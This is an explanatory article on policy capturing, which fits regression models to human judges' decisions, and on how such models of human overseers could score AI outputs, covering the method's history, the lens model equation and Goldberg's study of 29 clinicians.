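# Capturing human overseers' judgment policies as explicit models for supervising AI

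## What is policy capturing, and how is it done?

Policy capturing is a method for turning a person's judgments into a formula. A researcher shows the person a series of cases, records a judgment on each, and fits a statistical model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the judgments from measured features of the cases. Psychologists developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s, at first to study how clinicians interpret psychological tests. Researchers have since applied it to doctors, accountants, social workers, recruiters and courts.

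Policy capturing also has a use in supervising AI. Developers rely on people, called overseers, to rate an AI system's answers, choose the better of two answers, or approve an action before the system carries it out. Developers use these judgments to train, test or restrict the system. AI systems produce far more than overseers can read, so people judge only a small share of the output, and an overseer may approve an answer one day and reject the same answer a few days later. A formula that reproduced the overseer's judgments would need very little computation to score every output, and it would give the same answer the same score each time. Developers already use reward models, which are trained on human ratings or choices and score an AI's outputs during training. But reward models are usually large neural networks, and nobody can read the overseers' standards from their parameters. A captured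 policy has only a handful of weights, which people can read directly.

In this literature, a judge is anyone whose judgments a researcher models, such as a psychiatrist, a magistrate or an overseer. A cue is a measured feature of a case that the judge could use, such as a test score or whether an answer cites a source. The criterion is the true outcome or quality that the judge is trying to estimate, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether an answer is correct. The fitted model, with its cues and weights, is the judge's captured policy.

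Judges can err through noise, which is unsystematic variation in their judgments, or through bias, which is error that recurs in the same direction. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, attributed noise to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which lead a clinician to judge the same case differently on different days. A regression averages over this noise, which is why Goldberg found that models of clinicians were generally a little more accurate than the clinicians. The regression keeps the bias, so if an overseer rates long answers higher whether or not they are good, the formula will include a weight on length.

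### Where the method comes from

The idea predates the term "policy capturing". Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, traces it to 1917, when Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn. Experts made such ratings in the spring to predict the size of the crop. Hughes built a model of a typical expert, and its predictions followed the experts' ratings closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear.

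Policy capturing grew out of the psychology of perception. Egon Brunswik held that people infer what they want to know from cues that are each only partly reliable. He drew this as a lens, with the criterion (what the person wants to know) on one side, the judgment on the other and the cues between them. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, illustrate the lens with a bail hearing. The court wants to know whether a defendant will abscond, and has to judge from cues such as the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. Community ties may be the better predictor, but some defendants with no permanent home turn up for trial and some with a home do not.

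Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied the lens model to clinical judgment in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots. Hammond fitted a regression to each clinician's estimates for 39 of the patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between the predicted and actual estimates was .85.

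The name "policy capturing" came from the US Air Force's personnel laboratory at Lackland, where researchers were working on how to assign people to jobs. Joe Ward, one of those researchers, told the story in a message preserved in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*. His group had recognised that the task was mathematically the same as a known problem in linear programming. To solve it, they needed a table of the value to the Air Force of every person in every job, but everyone told them that nobody knew those values. The group replied that, in that case, the Air Force could do without its counsellors and assign people at random. Since the counsellors were presumably doing some good, the researchers decided to fit regressions to the counsellors' decisions and fill in the table with the predicted values. An AI developer with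 millions of outputs and a few thousand ratings has much the same problem, because most of the outputs have no rating.

Accounts differ on when the phrase "policy capturing" first appeared in print. Dhami and colleagues credit Bottenberg and Christal, two of Ward's colleagues, with coining it in 1961. James Naylor, who worked for Lackland under contract, remembered his own October 1964 report as the first, but Madden (1963) had already used the phrase in the title *Application to job evaluation of policy-capturing model*. Thomas Stewart, a leading figure in the Brunswikian school, objected to the phrase because he thought researchers only analyse judgment and don't capture anything. He preferred "judgment analysis", which some writers now reserve for studies that model the criterion as well as the judge.

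Hoffman, at the Oregon Research Institute, set out the linear model of a single judge in detail in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). A paramorphic model reproduces the judge's outputs but is not claimed to reproduce the process behind them. Robyn Dawes later called using such a model in the judge's place "bootstrapping". Most writers now say "judgmental bootstrapping", because statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated resampling technique.

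### Judgments, outcomes and stated rules

A captured policy and an actuarial model can both be weighted sums of cues, so you can't tell them apart from the formula alone. An analyst fits a captured policy to judgments, but builds an actuarial model by regressing recorded outcomes on the cues, with no judge involved. Psychologists argued fiercely over actuarial models after Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction.

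In a study Armstrong describes, Werner and colleagues asked 15 psychiatrists to predict which of 40 mental patients would become violent. The patients' suspiciousness correlated +.49 with the psychiatrists' predictions and −.03 with actual assaults. A policy captured from the predictions would most likely give suspiciousness a large weight, while an actuarial model fitted to the assaults would give it almost none.

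Goldberg was clear that analysts should fit the model to records of the outcome where acceptable ones exist, and model the judge only where they don't. The actuarial approach therefore suits some AI output, such as code, which either passes its tests or fails them. But there is no such record of whether a summary is fair or medical advice is prudent, or it comes only years later, so developers have little besides judgments to fit the model to.

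An expert system, in the usual sense, is built from experts' descriptions of their own rules. An interviewer asks the overseer how she decides and records her answer as instructions or weights. (Armstrong uses the term more widely and counts bootstrapping, which infers the rules from the expert's forecasts, as one type of expert system.) Stated weights can be wrong even when the expert is sincere. Houston, in *The Use of Judgement Analysis and A Modified Canonical JAN*, gives the example of an instructor who wants three statistics tests to count equally and adds up the marks. Mary scores 30, 40 and 50, and Joe scores 50, 40 and 30, so both total 120. The average mark is 30 on every test, but the standard deviations are 4, 8 and 12. Joe's 50 on the first test is 5 standard deviations above the average, while Mary's 50 on the third is only about 1.7 above. Across the three tests, Joe averages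 2.08 standard deviations above the mean and Mary 0.97. By adding raw marks, the instructor had in effect given the third test three times the weight of the first.

Ward later proposed an intermediate method called policy specifying. The judge writes down a formula, looks at the scores it produces, and revises it until the scores seem right. Ward thought this made it easier for judges to express interactions, where the importance of one cue depends on the value of another.

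### Choosing the cues and the cases

A study begins with a list of cues. Hoffman required that every case have a value on every cue, that the values be numbers or categories, and that each cue's values can at least be ranked from less to more. He accepted that these conditions exclude much of what a clinician picks up in an interview, but argued that without them nobody could establish what information the judge had used.

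Armstrong advises asking several experts, without leading them, what they look at, and then adding cues they may not know they use. An interviewer may believe she is attending to job skills while the candidate's height, looks and accent sway her. An overseer of a chatbot might likewise be swayed by a confident tone but leave it off the list. The list still has to be short. Armstrong thinks regression studies can seldom handle more than five cues, and that even three can strain them, though many published studies use more.

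Coding the cues takes as much care as selecting them. A linear formula assumes that each extra unit of a cue moves the judgment by the same amount, which is often false. In Armstrong's example, a committee hiring new PhDs sees no publications as a bad sign and a few as a good one, but is suspicious of a great many. A linear formula can represent this pattern with two yes-or-no cues, one for having published at all and one for having published more than six papers.

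The cases can be real or constructed. In a factorial design, the researcher crosses the levels of the cues so that every combination appears equally often. For example, if AI answers are either short or long and either cite a source or do not, the researcher uses equal numbers of all four types. The cues are then uncorrelated, so the regression can separate their effects. Constructed cases are also efficient. The most informative cases for estimating relative weights are high on one cue and low on another, because they force a trade-off (Brunswik Society, 2022), and such cases rarely occur naturally when the cues go together.

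Brunswik objected to factorial designs because they can produce combinations that do not exist in the world, while people form their habits of judgment on combinations that do. Researchers have mostly not followed his advice, even those in his own tradition. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 studies and found that 43% of the 74 in Brunswik's tradition used real cases, compared with 19% of the other 69. In each group, more than three-quarters of the studies with constructed cases used a factorial design, and only two factorial studies across both groups screened out unrealistic combinations.

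Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that had compared the policies produced by the two approaches; six reported a difference and three did not. One of the six is weaker evidence than it appears. Phelps and Shanteau had seven livestock experts rate breeding pigs, and the experts appeared to use about ten cues when they read constructed descriptions and about one when they looked at photographs. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, pointed out that each expert had made 128 judgments of descriptions and only 16 of photographs. With so few judgments, a cue needs a very large effect to reach statistical significance, and many of the cues were more strongly related to the judgments of photographs than to those of descriptions.

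*The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002) reports on 40 recruiters who judged 60 actual résumés or profiles that summarised them. The recruiters were more lenient when judging the profiles, agreed more with one another and used the cues differently, and a formula accounted for more of the variation in their judgments. A developer who captures an overseer's policy from summaries of AI answers should therefore expect a closer fit than the full answers would give, and should check the policy against the answers themselves.

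### How many cases, and how to collect the judgments

The number of cases depends on the number of cues and on how far the cues overlap. Beckstead gives the quantities that determine the standard error of a weight, which is the margin of uncertainty around it:

SE(bᵢ) = (s_J / sᵢ) × √[ (1 − R²_J) / ((1 − R²ᵢ)(m − k − 1)) ]

Here s_J is the standard deviation of the judgments and sᵢ that of the cue. R²_J is the share of the variance in the judgments that the formula accounts for, and R²ᵢ is the share of the variance in this cue that the other cues account for. There are m cases and k cues. More cases shrink the error, while extra cues and overlap between cues enlarge it. If the other cues account for half the variance in one cue, the researcher needs about twice as many cases to estimate its weight as precisely as if it were uncorrelated with the others.

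Rules of thumb for the number of cases vary. Stewart recommended at least 50 cases for four to ten uncorrelated cues, or five to twelve cases per cue. Ray Cooksey, who wrote the standard textbook, put the best number nearer 80 or 90. Armstrong accepts 20 constructed cases but wants more than 100 real ones, where cues overlap and measurements contain errors. Most of the studies that Dhami and colleagues reviewed used around 50.

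Policy capturing takes little of the judge's time. Stewart found that most people can make 40 to 75 judgments in an hour, and in a study by Beckstead and a colleague, 15 judges took an average of 32 minutes to judge 80 cases with eight cues each. An overseer could make enough judgments to capture their policy in an afternoon, although a long AI answer takes longer to read than eight numbers.

The researcher should include some cases twice, to measure the judge's consistency, and leave others out of the fitting, to test the model. Dhami and Ayton's British study of bail decisions, which Dhami and Mumpower use as their example of the procedure, did both. The researchers drew nine cues from the literature on bail, legal guidelines, training, interviews and observation of hearings. They mailed 41 hypothetical cases to 81 judges, who decided in each whether to grant bail unconditionally, grant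 it with conditions or remand the defendant in custody. Seven of the cases were duplicates and seven were for testing. That left 27 distinct cases for fitting, or three per cue, which is low by any of the rules above.

Participants in the bail study did make the kind of decision that courts make. Dhami and colleagues criticise another study in which doctors rated how likely they were to prescribe a drug, because in practice a doctor either prescribes it or does not. If an overseer's job is to approve or block actions, they should do the same in the study, and the analysis can use logistic regression, which predicts the probability of approval, instead of linear regression.

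### Fitting the formula

With the judgments in hand, the researcher fits the equation

J = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + ... + bₖXₖ

where J is the predicted judgment, the X's are the cues, the b's are their weights and b₀ is a constant. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and actual judgments as small as possible in total.

An invented example shows the parts. Suppose that an overseer scores 60 AI answers from 0 to 100, and that a researcher codes three cues for each answer: the number of factual errors (X₁), whether it cites a source (X₂, 1 for yes and 0 for no) and its length in hundreds of words (X₃). The fit yields

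J = 70 − 12X₁ + 10X₂ − 2X₃

The formula starts at 70 points, subtracts 12 for each error, adds 10 for citing a source, and subtracts 2 for every hundred words. One answer has one error, cites a source and is 400 words long, so its predicted score is 70 − 12 + 10 − 8 = 60. The overseer gave it 67, so the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one, is +7.

Those seven points could be noise, in which case the overseer would probably score the answer differently on a second reading. She may have rewarded something that nobody coded, such as a clear worked example. Or her rule may be nonlinear, unlike the formula, so that she deducts five points for a first error and twenty for a second. One residual isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Repeated cases can reveal noise, and a pattern in the residuals of similar answers can point to a missing cue or a nonlinear rule.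 The weight of −2 on length only describes how the overseer scored long answers, and we would need the criterion to check whether she was right to mark them down.

Weights within a policy are hard to compare when the cues have different units. In the example, weights of 12 for errors and 2 for length don't mean that errors are six times as important. Researchers often put all the cues on a common scale, which gives standardised weights, but these mislead when cues correlate. In Hoffman's two-cue case, the first cue correlates .40 with the judgments. The second has no correlation with the judgments but correlates .707 with the first. The regression gives them standardised weights of .800 and −.566, and would do so even if the judge had never seen the second cue. Hoffman proposed a relative weight instead, which is the standardised weight times the cue's correlation with the judgments, divided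 by R². These relative weights add up to one, and in his case they are 1.00 and 0. There is no agreement on the best index. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the raw weights, on the grounds that they stay the same when the correlations among the cues change.

Many researchers also count a cue as used only if its weight is statistically significant, a practice Beckstead calls dubious. In a textbook example with six cues and 30 cases, one cue just misses significance, and he calculates that the test would miss a real effect of the observed size 58% of the time. The same weight would have been significant with ten more cases of the same kind. So if a developer tests whether overseers attend to the presence of sources, a non-significant weight does not show that they ignore it.

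### Testing the fit

A formula with several weights always fits the cases used to derive it somewhat too well, so it should be tested on new cases. Hoffman reported two judges who had rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. Their formulas correlated .948 and .829 with their judgments on the original cases, and .937 and .837 on new ones, so the fit barely changed. Few researchers run this test. Dhami and colleagues had hoped to compare results on new cases across their 143 studies but gave up because so few reported any.

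The correlation between the formula's predictions and the judge's judgments is called the judge's consistency, written Rs. It should not reach 1, because no formula can predict random error. If each judgment is a stable part plus random error, the correlation between the first and second judgments of the repeated cases (the retest reliability) estimates the stable share of the variance. The square root of that share is the highest correlation any formula can be expected to reach with a single round of judgments. Dividing Rs by this square root estimates how strongly the formula's predictions correlate with the stable part of the judgments.

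A weighted sum accounted for practically all the stable variance in the ratings of one of Hoffman's two judges. That judge had a fit of .948 and a retest reliability of .876, which give a corrected fit slightly above 1. This can happen because both numbers are estimates. The other judge had a fit of .829 and a reliability of .836, for a corrected fit of .907. About 18% of the stable variance remained unexplained, so this judge was doing something regular that the linear formula missed.

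This comparison requires repeated cases. Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues (2021), in *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique*, found a retest reliability figure in only 164 of 955 policy-capturing studies. The average was .78, which limits a model's correlation with a typical judge to about .88. An overseer model that correlates .85 with its overseer may therefore be near that limit, but if the overseer is unusually consistent, a model with the same correlation would miss a good deal of how they judge.

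### Grouping overseers by policy

An AI developer may employ hundreds of raters and will want to know whether they share a policy. The Lackland group devised a technique for this called judgment analysis (JAN). It starts with a separate equation for each judge and computes R², the share of the variance in all the judgments that these equations together account for. It then merges the two judges whose equations are most alike, gives them a common equation, and computes R² again. The merging continues until one equation covers all the judges. R² falls at each step, and a sudden drop means that the last merger combined people who judge differently. Houston reports a rule of thumb that treats a loss of more than .05 as too much.

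By that rule, students at the University of Northern Colorado had one policy for rating their teachers. Houston and a colleague treated each of the university's seven schools and colleges as a judge, and merging all seven lowered R² by only about .025. Houston also found essentially one policy among the faculty who judged doctoral applicants there, but when other researchers repeated that study with twelve faculty members at the University of North Dakota, they found at least two.

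The technique needs a lot of data, and Houston recommends at least 100 cases per judge and no more than ten cues. Without it, however, disagreements between judges can go unnoticed. If half of a developer's overseers add two points for every hundred words and the other half subtract two, a single formula for the whole staff will give length a weight of about zero, which doesn't describe any of them.

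## Why can a model of a judge be more accurate than the judge?

The formula in a captured policy can track the criterion better than the judge does, even though nothing about the criterion goes into it, because it leaves out the judge's noise. If an overseer normally takes 12 points off for a factual error, the formula takes off 12 every time, but she will sometimes miss the error because she is tired, or take off 20 because the previous answer annoyed her.

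Goldberg gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates, from telephone calls, how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. Suppose the estimates correlate about .40 with what the callers go on to do. Goldberg thought it might be possible to raise that figure to .50 without collecting data on outcomes, because random error in the estimates can only lower their validity. But a regression that removes the error also removes anything valid that the psychologist noticed and the formula leaves out, such as a caller's tone of voice. The model will be more accurate than the psychologist only if removing the error improves accuracy more than losing that information reduces it.

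### The lens model equation

Hammond and two colleagues worked out the algebra for this comparison in 1964, and Tucker rewrote it in the same year in the form that researchers now use:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

To calculate the terms, the analyst runs two regressions on the same cases and cues. One predicts the judgments, as in any policy-capturing study, and the other predicts the criterion.

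- rₐ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the criterion, the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues. No linear formula that uses these cues can have a higher validity on these cases.
- Rₛ is again the judge's consistency (the fit of the captured policy).
- G is the judge's knowledge, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 if the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the best formula does.
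- C is the unmodelled part, the correlation between what the two regressions leave over. It is positive if the judge tends to go above the captured policy in the same cases where the criterion is higher than the cues suggest.

The equation follows from how least squares works. When the judgments and the criterion are standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, each regression splits its variable into a part the cues predict and a residual. The predicted parts have standard deviations of Rₛ and Rₑ, and the residuals have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₛ²) and √(1 − Rₑ²). The correlation between judgments and criterion is the average of their product, which expands into four products. Least squares leaves a residual uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues, so the two products that pair a residual with a predicted part average zero. The product of the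 two predicted parts averages G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and the product of the two residuals averages C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the equation a precise mathematical identity. It holds for any set of cases, whether or not the judge thinks linearly. But it requires the criterion, so a developer needs some answers of known quality to compute an overseer's knowledge or the unmodelled part. The developer can compute her consistency from her ratings alone.

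*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) points out that missing cues and nonlinear rules can produce residuals and can also make C differ from zero. Suppose an overseer notices that an answer addresses the wrong question, which nobody coded as a cue. She scores the answer lower than her captured policy predicts, and the answer really is worse than its cues suggest. Cases like this make C positive. If her departures from the policy are pure noise, C is about zero.

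### When the model wins and when the judge does

The captured policy is a weighted sum of the cues, so it has no residual of its own. Its correlation with the criterion is therefore G·Rₑ. Goldberg gets the same result by setting Rₛ to 1 in the equation, which describes a judge who applies the policy with perfect consistency. Subtracting the judge's validity from the model's gives the model's advantage:

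Advantage = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by applying the policy inconsistently. The second is the accuracy the judge gains from valid information that the formula leaves out. The model is more accurate than the judge if the loss is larger than the gain.

If C is zero, the model's validity is the judge's validity divided by the judge's consistency. A model of the psychologist at the suicide prevention centre would raise validity from .40 to .50 if his consistency were .80 and everything outside his captured policy were noise. If a weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion perfectly, the second term disappears, and the model beats any inconsistent judge whose validity is above zero. When the judge is almost perfectly consistent, the model and the judge give nearly the same answers, so they are about equally accurate. If an overseer's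 weights point the wrong way, G and the first term are negative, and applying her weights more consistently makes the results worse.

Rearranging the formula shows how much the judge has to know beyond the model. The judge wins only if

C > [G·Rₑ / √(1 − Rₑ²)] × √[(1 − Rₛ) / (1 + Rₛ)]

A less consistent judge therefore needs a higher C to remain more accurate than the model. A judge with better knowledge of the cues also needs a higher C, because the model then applies a better policy.

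This argument requires the regression to recover the judge's weights from noisy judgments, which it can do because the noise is unrelated to the cues. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, explains that random error in the judgments lowers their correlations with all the cues by the same factor. On average, the standardised weights shrink by that factor too, so they keep their proportions and the formula still ranks the cases in the same order. However, the noise makes each weight less certain.

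Dawes attached a condition to this explanation when he first gave it in 1971, which was that the judge's lapses must not depend systematically on the cues. An overseer who tires halfway through long answers, and so misses the errors in them, breaks this condition. Her lapses raise the scores of long answers, and the regression will count the effect as part of her policy. (A year later Dawes doubted that consistency was the main explanation at all, because formulas with random weights in the right direction did about as well as models of judges.)

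### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

In practice, neither judges nor outcomes are perfectly predictable, so Goldberg needed data to find out which of the two terms is usually larger. He used judgments that Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis, which involves losing contact with reality, or neurosis, which does not. A little under half were psychotic. All had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that produces a profile of 11 scores.

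Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists, who varied in training and experience, to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's profile. He chose this task because clinicians widely believed that psychotic and neurotic profiles differ in the pattern of their scores, so adding up the scores should work badly. The clinicians therefore had reason to look for patterns, and a linear model of their ratings would not capture any they found.

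Goldberg regressed each clinician's ratings on the 11 scores and compared the validity of the resulting model with that of the clinician. The average validity was .28 for the clinicians and .31 for their models. Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were each more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The largest gain in validity was .07 and the largest loss was .01.

These results come from one task, and all 29 clinicians rated the same patients, so the 25 wins are not independent. The gain is also small in absolute terms. A validity of .28 means the ratings account for about 8% of the variation in diagnosis, and .31 means just under 10%.

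Goldberg also reported the average value of each term in the equation. Knowledge (G) was .68, the predictability of the diagnosis (Rₑ) was .46, consistency (Rₛ) was .77 and the unmodelled part (C) was .08. The clinicians' inconsistency therefore cost them

.68 × .46 × (1 − .77) = .072

and the valid information outside their captured policies gave them back

.08 × .89 × .64 = .046

The difference is .026, which matches Goldberg's .028 apart from rounding. The clinicians did pick up something valid that a linear formula misses, and this made up for well over half of the accuracy they lost through inconsistency. They would have needed a C of about .13 to be as accurate as their models.

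In one of the seven groups, made up of 181 patients, the clinicians were clearly more accurate than their models, with a validity of .20 for the typical clinician and .13 for the typical model. Knowledge was only .24, so applying the clinicians' weights more consistently added just .03 to the models' validity. The unmodelled part was .19, which added about .10 to the clinicians' validity. A developer could run into the same problem by fitting a model of overseers to one kind of AI output and using it on another kind, where its weights hardly predict quality. The overseers might still recognise a bad answer, but the model would have little basis for detecting it.

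Goldberg had fitted each model to the same cases on which he compared it with the clinician, which gave the model an advantage. He therefore repeated the comparison, fitting the models to part of the sample and testing them on the rest. When he used half the cases for fitting, 86% of the models were still more accurate than their clinicians. The share was 79% with a seventh of the cases and 72% with a tenth, or 86 patients. The average gain in accuracy fell only from .03 to .02.

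Models fitted to fewer cases outperformed the clinicians less often. Among the 200 patients from the clinic where the clinicians were most accurate, all 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled when Goldberg used every case for fitting. When he fitted the models to 50 cases and tested them on the other 150, 86% were more accurate. With 33 cases, 62% were, and the average gain in accuracy fell to .01. Thirty-three cases is three for each of the 11 cues, the same ratio as in the British bail study.

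### What averaging the judges does

Goldberg also averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient and treated the averages as the ratings of a single composite judge. The composite had a validity of .35, compared with .28 for the typical clinician and .31 for the typical model. Modelling the composite did not improve on it, since a regression fitted to the averaged ratings had a validity of .33.

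The terms of the equation show why. Averaging raised consistency from .77 to .89 because one clinician's random errors tend to cancel another's. If the errors are independent and equally large, the average of 29 ratings has 1/29 the error variance of a single rating. The clinicians' personal quirks also partly cancel. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a similar effect among 16 insurance agency managers who judged profiles of sales staff. Captured policies correlated between .45 and .70 with individual managers' judgments of new cases, and .74 with the managers' average judgment.

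With most of the noise gone, a larger share of what the regression leaves out is something that the clinicians have in common, and some of it is valid. C rose from .08 to .13, while G rose slightly to .72. Inconsistency now cost the composite only

.72 × .46 × (1 − .89) = .036

and the unmodelled part was worth

.13 × .89 × .45 = .052

so replacing the composite by its model lowered validity by about .02. The regression had little noise left to remove, and it threw away some of the clinicians' shared skill.

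Goldberg concluded that pooling several people's judgments may generally improve accuracy more than modelling does. But pooling requires every clinician to judge every case. The 29 clinicians had made almost 25,000 ratings, and each new patient would need another 29. A model of the pooled judgments needs no further ratings, and it was still more accurate than the typical clinician or the typical clinician's model. Goldberg recommended it for when experts' time is scarce, as it usually is in AI supervision. A developer could have a group of overseers rate the same few hundred answers, average their scores, fit a formula to the averages and apply it to all other answers.

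With only two or three overseers per answer, the average will still contain a good deal of noise, and modelling may still improve it. Goldberg thought so, but his evidence was limited. In 1967, Cooke had pooled the judgments of six MMPI experts and found that the pooled judgments had higher retest reliability than any one expert's, but Cooke's analysis could not show whether a model of the pooled judgments was more valid than the judgments themselves.

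Modelling only the best judge would be better still, if there were a way to identify that person without the criterion. The table shows how much the choice of judge mattered among Goldberg's clinicians.

| Source of the prediction | Validity across all 861 patients |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | .46 |
| Actuarial formula | .44 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 |
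| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Average of the 29 clinicians | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | .31 |
| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Least accurate model of a clinician | .16 |
| Least accurate clinician | .14 |

The most accurate model came from the third most accurate clinician, and Goldberg found no reliable way to identify it without the diagnoses. Consistency was unrelated to accuracy, so it didn't help. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the group were about as accurate as the group, while models of those who disagreed were either much more accurate or much less. A developer who promotes the most consistent overseers, or drops those who disagree with the majority, can't assume that accuracy will improve.

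The actuarial formula in the table simply adds a patient's scores on three MMPI scales, including those for paranoia and schizophrenia, and subtracts the scores on two others. Goldberg had derived it in earlier work on predicting the same diagnoses. It was more accurate than all 29 clinicians and all 29 models. Modelling raised accuracy from .28 to .31 for the typical clinician, while the formula reached .44, so better weights mattered far more here than greater consistency.

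### A task with a nonlinear answer

The idea that a model might outperform its judge is older than Goldberg's study. In *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, Yntema and Torgerson (1961) proposed that people tell a computer how they want decisions made and then let it make them. They thought the resulting decisions might sometimes be better than those the person would make case by case.

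Yntema and Torgerson also ran an experiment, which Dawes describes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, in which people learned to estimate the values of ellipses. The ellipses varied in size, eccentricity and greyness, and the experimenters set each one's value to ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its levels on the three features. Two features had six levels and the third had five, giving 180 different ellipses. The participants saw them repeatedly and learned the true value after each estimate.

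This formula is not additive, because the effect of each feature depends on the other two. If the levels are numbered from 1, raising i from 1 to 6 adds 10 to the value when j and k are both 1, and 50 when they are both 5. A linear model has to give i the same effect everywhere, but a linear model of the judge's estimates was still more accurate than the judge. By the end of training, its validity was .89 and the judge's was .84. Goldberg attributes these figures to one participant, while Dawes presents them as averages.

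Goldberg found the result extremely compelling because the experimenters had deliberately made the task nonlinear. However, the best linear formula for the true values had a validity of .97, so it left only about 6% of their variance unexplained. Participants who learned exactly how the features combine could have gained very little accuracy from it, and even small inconsistencies would have reduced their accuracy by more. The experiment shows that a linear model can do nearly as well as a nonlinear one even when the true rule is nonlinear.

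Linear formulas do well here because a higher level of any feature always raises the value, whatever the levels of the other two. Dawes calls such relationships conditionally monotone and argues that they are common in the tasks psychologists study. For example, a higher score on the schizophrenia scale makes psychosis more likely whatever the patient's other scores are. Some judgments about AI output probably lack this property, because extra technical detail may improve an answer for a specialist but spoil it for a beginner. A formula with a single weight on detail would then miss most of what a competent overseer does, unless the analyst added a feature for the combination of detail and type of reader.

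Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that replacing judges with models of them improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Later meta-analyses also found a gain on average, although it varies considerably between tasks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, discusses a comparison of an algorithm with judges who decide which defendants to release. A model trained to predict the judges' decisions, without information on what the defendants later did, reduced crime more than the judges themselves, with crime measured mainly as failure to appear in court.

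### Modelling removes noise and keeps bias

The lens model equation can also describe agreement between two people, with the second person's judgments in place of the criterion. Doherty and colleagues drop the unmodelled term, which is usually small, so agreement is roughly G multiplied by the two people's consistencies. If two overseers have exactly the same policy and each has a consistency of .77, like Goldberg's clinicians, their scores will correlate only about .59. Their captured policies would agree perfectly, because the overseers differ only in their lapses. A manager who saw only their scores might wrongly conclude that they have different standards and send them both for retraining.

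Judges could also agree perfectly on something false. In their 1965 book *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, Cronbach and Gleser discussed a proposal by Ward and Davis to have a computer learn personnel assignments from people's past decisions. They expected weights taken from several people to be less affected by any one person's quirks. But they warned, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that the computer would copy any "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information".

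A simple example shows how much such a misconception can lower validity. Suppose that the quality of an AI's answers depends on their accuracy and not their length, that the two are uncorrelated, and that the best formula has a validity of .80. An overseer gives accuracy and length equal weight, which makes her G about .71. If her consistency is .80 and her lapses are pure noise, her validity is .71 × .80 × .80, or about .45. Her captured policy has a validity of .57, an improvement of about .11. It is still .23 below the best formula because it keeps her mistaken weight on length, and collecting more ratings from her will not reduce that gap.

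Adding overseers helps only if they make different mistakes. The single formula for the divided staff in the earlier example described none of them, but it may be more accurate than any of them because their opposite mistakes about length cancel out. If all the overseers reward length, averaging their judgments will give a more precise estimate of the weight they put on length but won't reduce that weight.

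But differences between overseers are not always mistakes. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count stable differences between judges as a kind of noise. Doherty and colleagues object that such differences often reflect honest disagreement about goals and values, and that people should examine them before trying to remove them. An overseer who puts more weight on caution in medical answers may have a reason that the others haven't considered, and averaging the overseers' judgments would hide it.

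The lens model equation cannot detect whether an overseer's scores are too high or too low on average, because correlations ignore differences in averages. An overseer who scores every answer 15 points too high can still have excellent validity. Her captured policy will also score answers 15 points too high, because a least-squares formula reproduces the average of the judgments used to fit it. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants to rank answers. But if the system releases every answer that scores above 60, it will release answers that deserve only 46. Stewart and Lusk's extended version of the equation (2000) includes this error, but using it still requires some cases where the true quality is known.

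## How large is the gain, and when does it disappear?

Across the published studies, replacing judges with models of them raises validity by an average of .07 to .09. For experts, the average gain is nearer .03 and may be zero. Camerer expected only a slight improvement, but he thought analysts could apply such models "blindly" where the criterion is missing or vague and still be confident of better predictions. Much of AI supervision lacks a clear criterion, but later syntheses give some reasons to be less confident than Camerer was.

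### The average gain

Karelaia and Hogarth collected five decades of studies that used the lens model equation. Their 2008 paper covers 249 task environments (each a judgment task under one set of conditions) from 86 articles. Their 2007 working paper covers 259 environments from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. In the working paper, mean validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for their models. However, 208 of the environments came from laboratory experiments, and three-quarters of those had only two or three cues, so judges often had little to notice beyond what the formula used. The average gain was .10 in the laboratory and .06 in the field.

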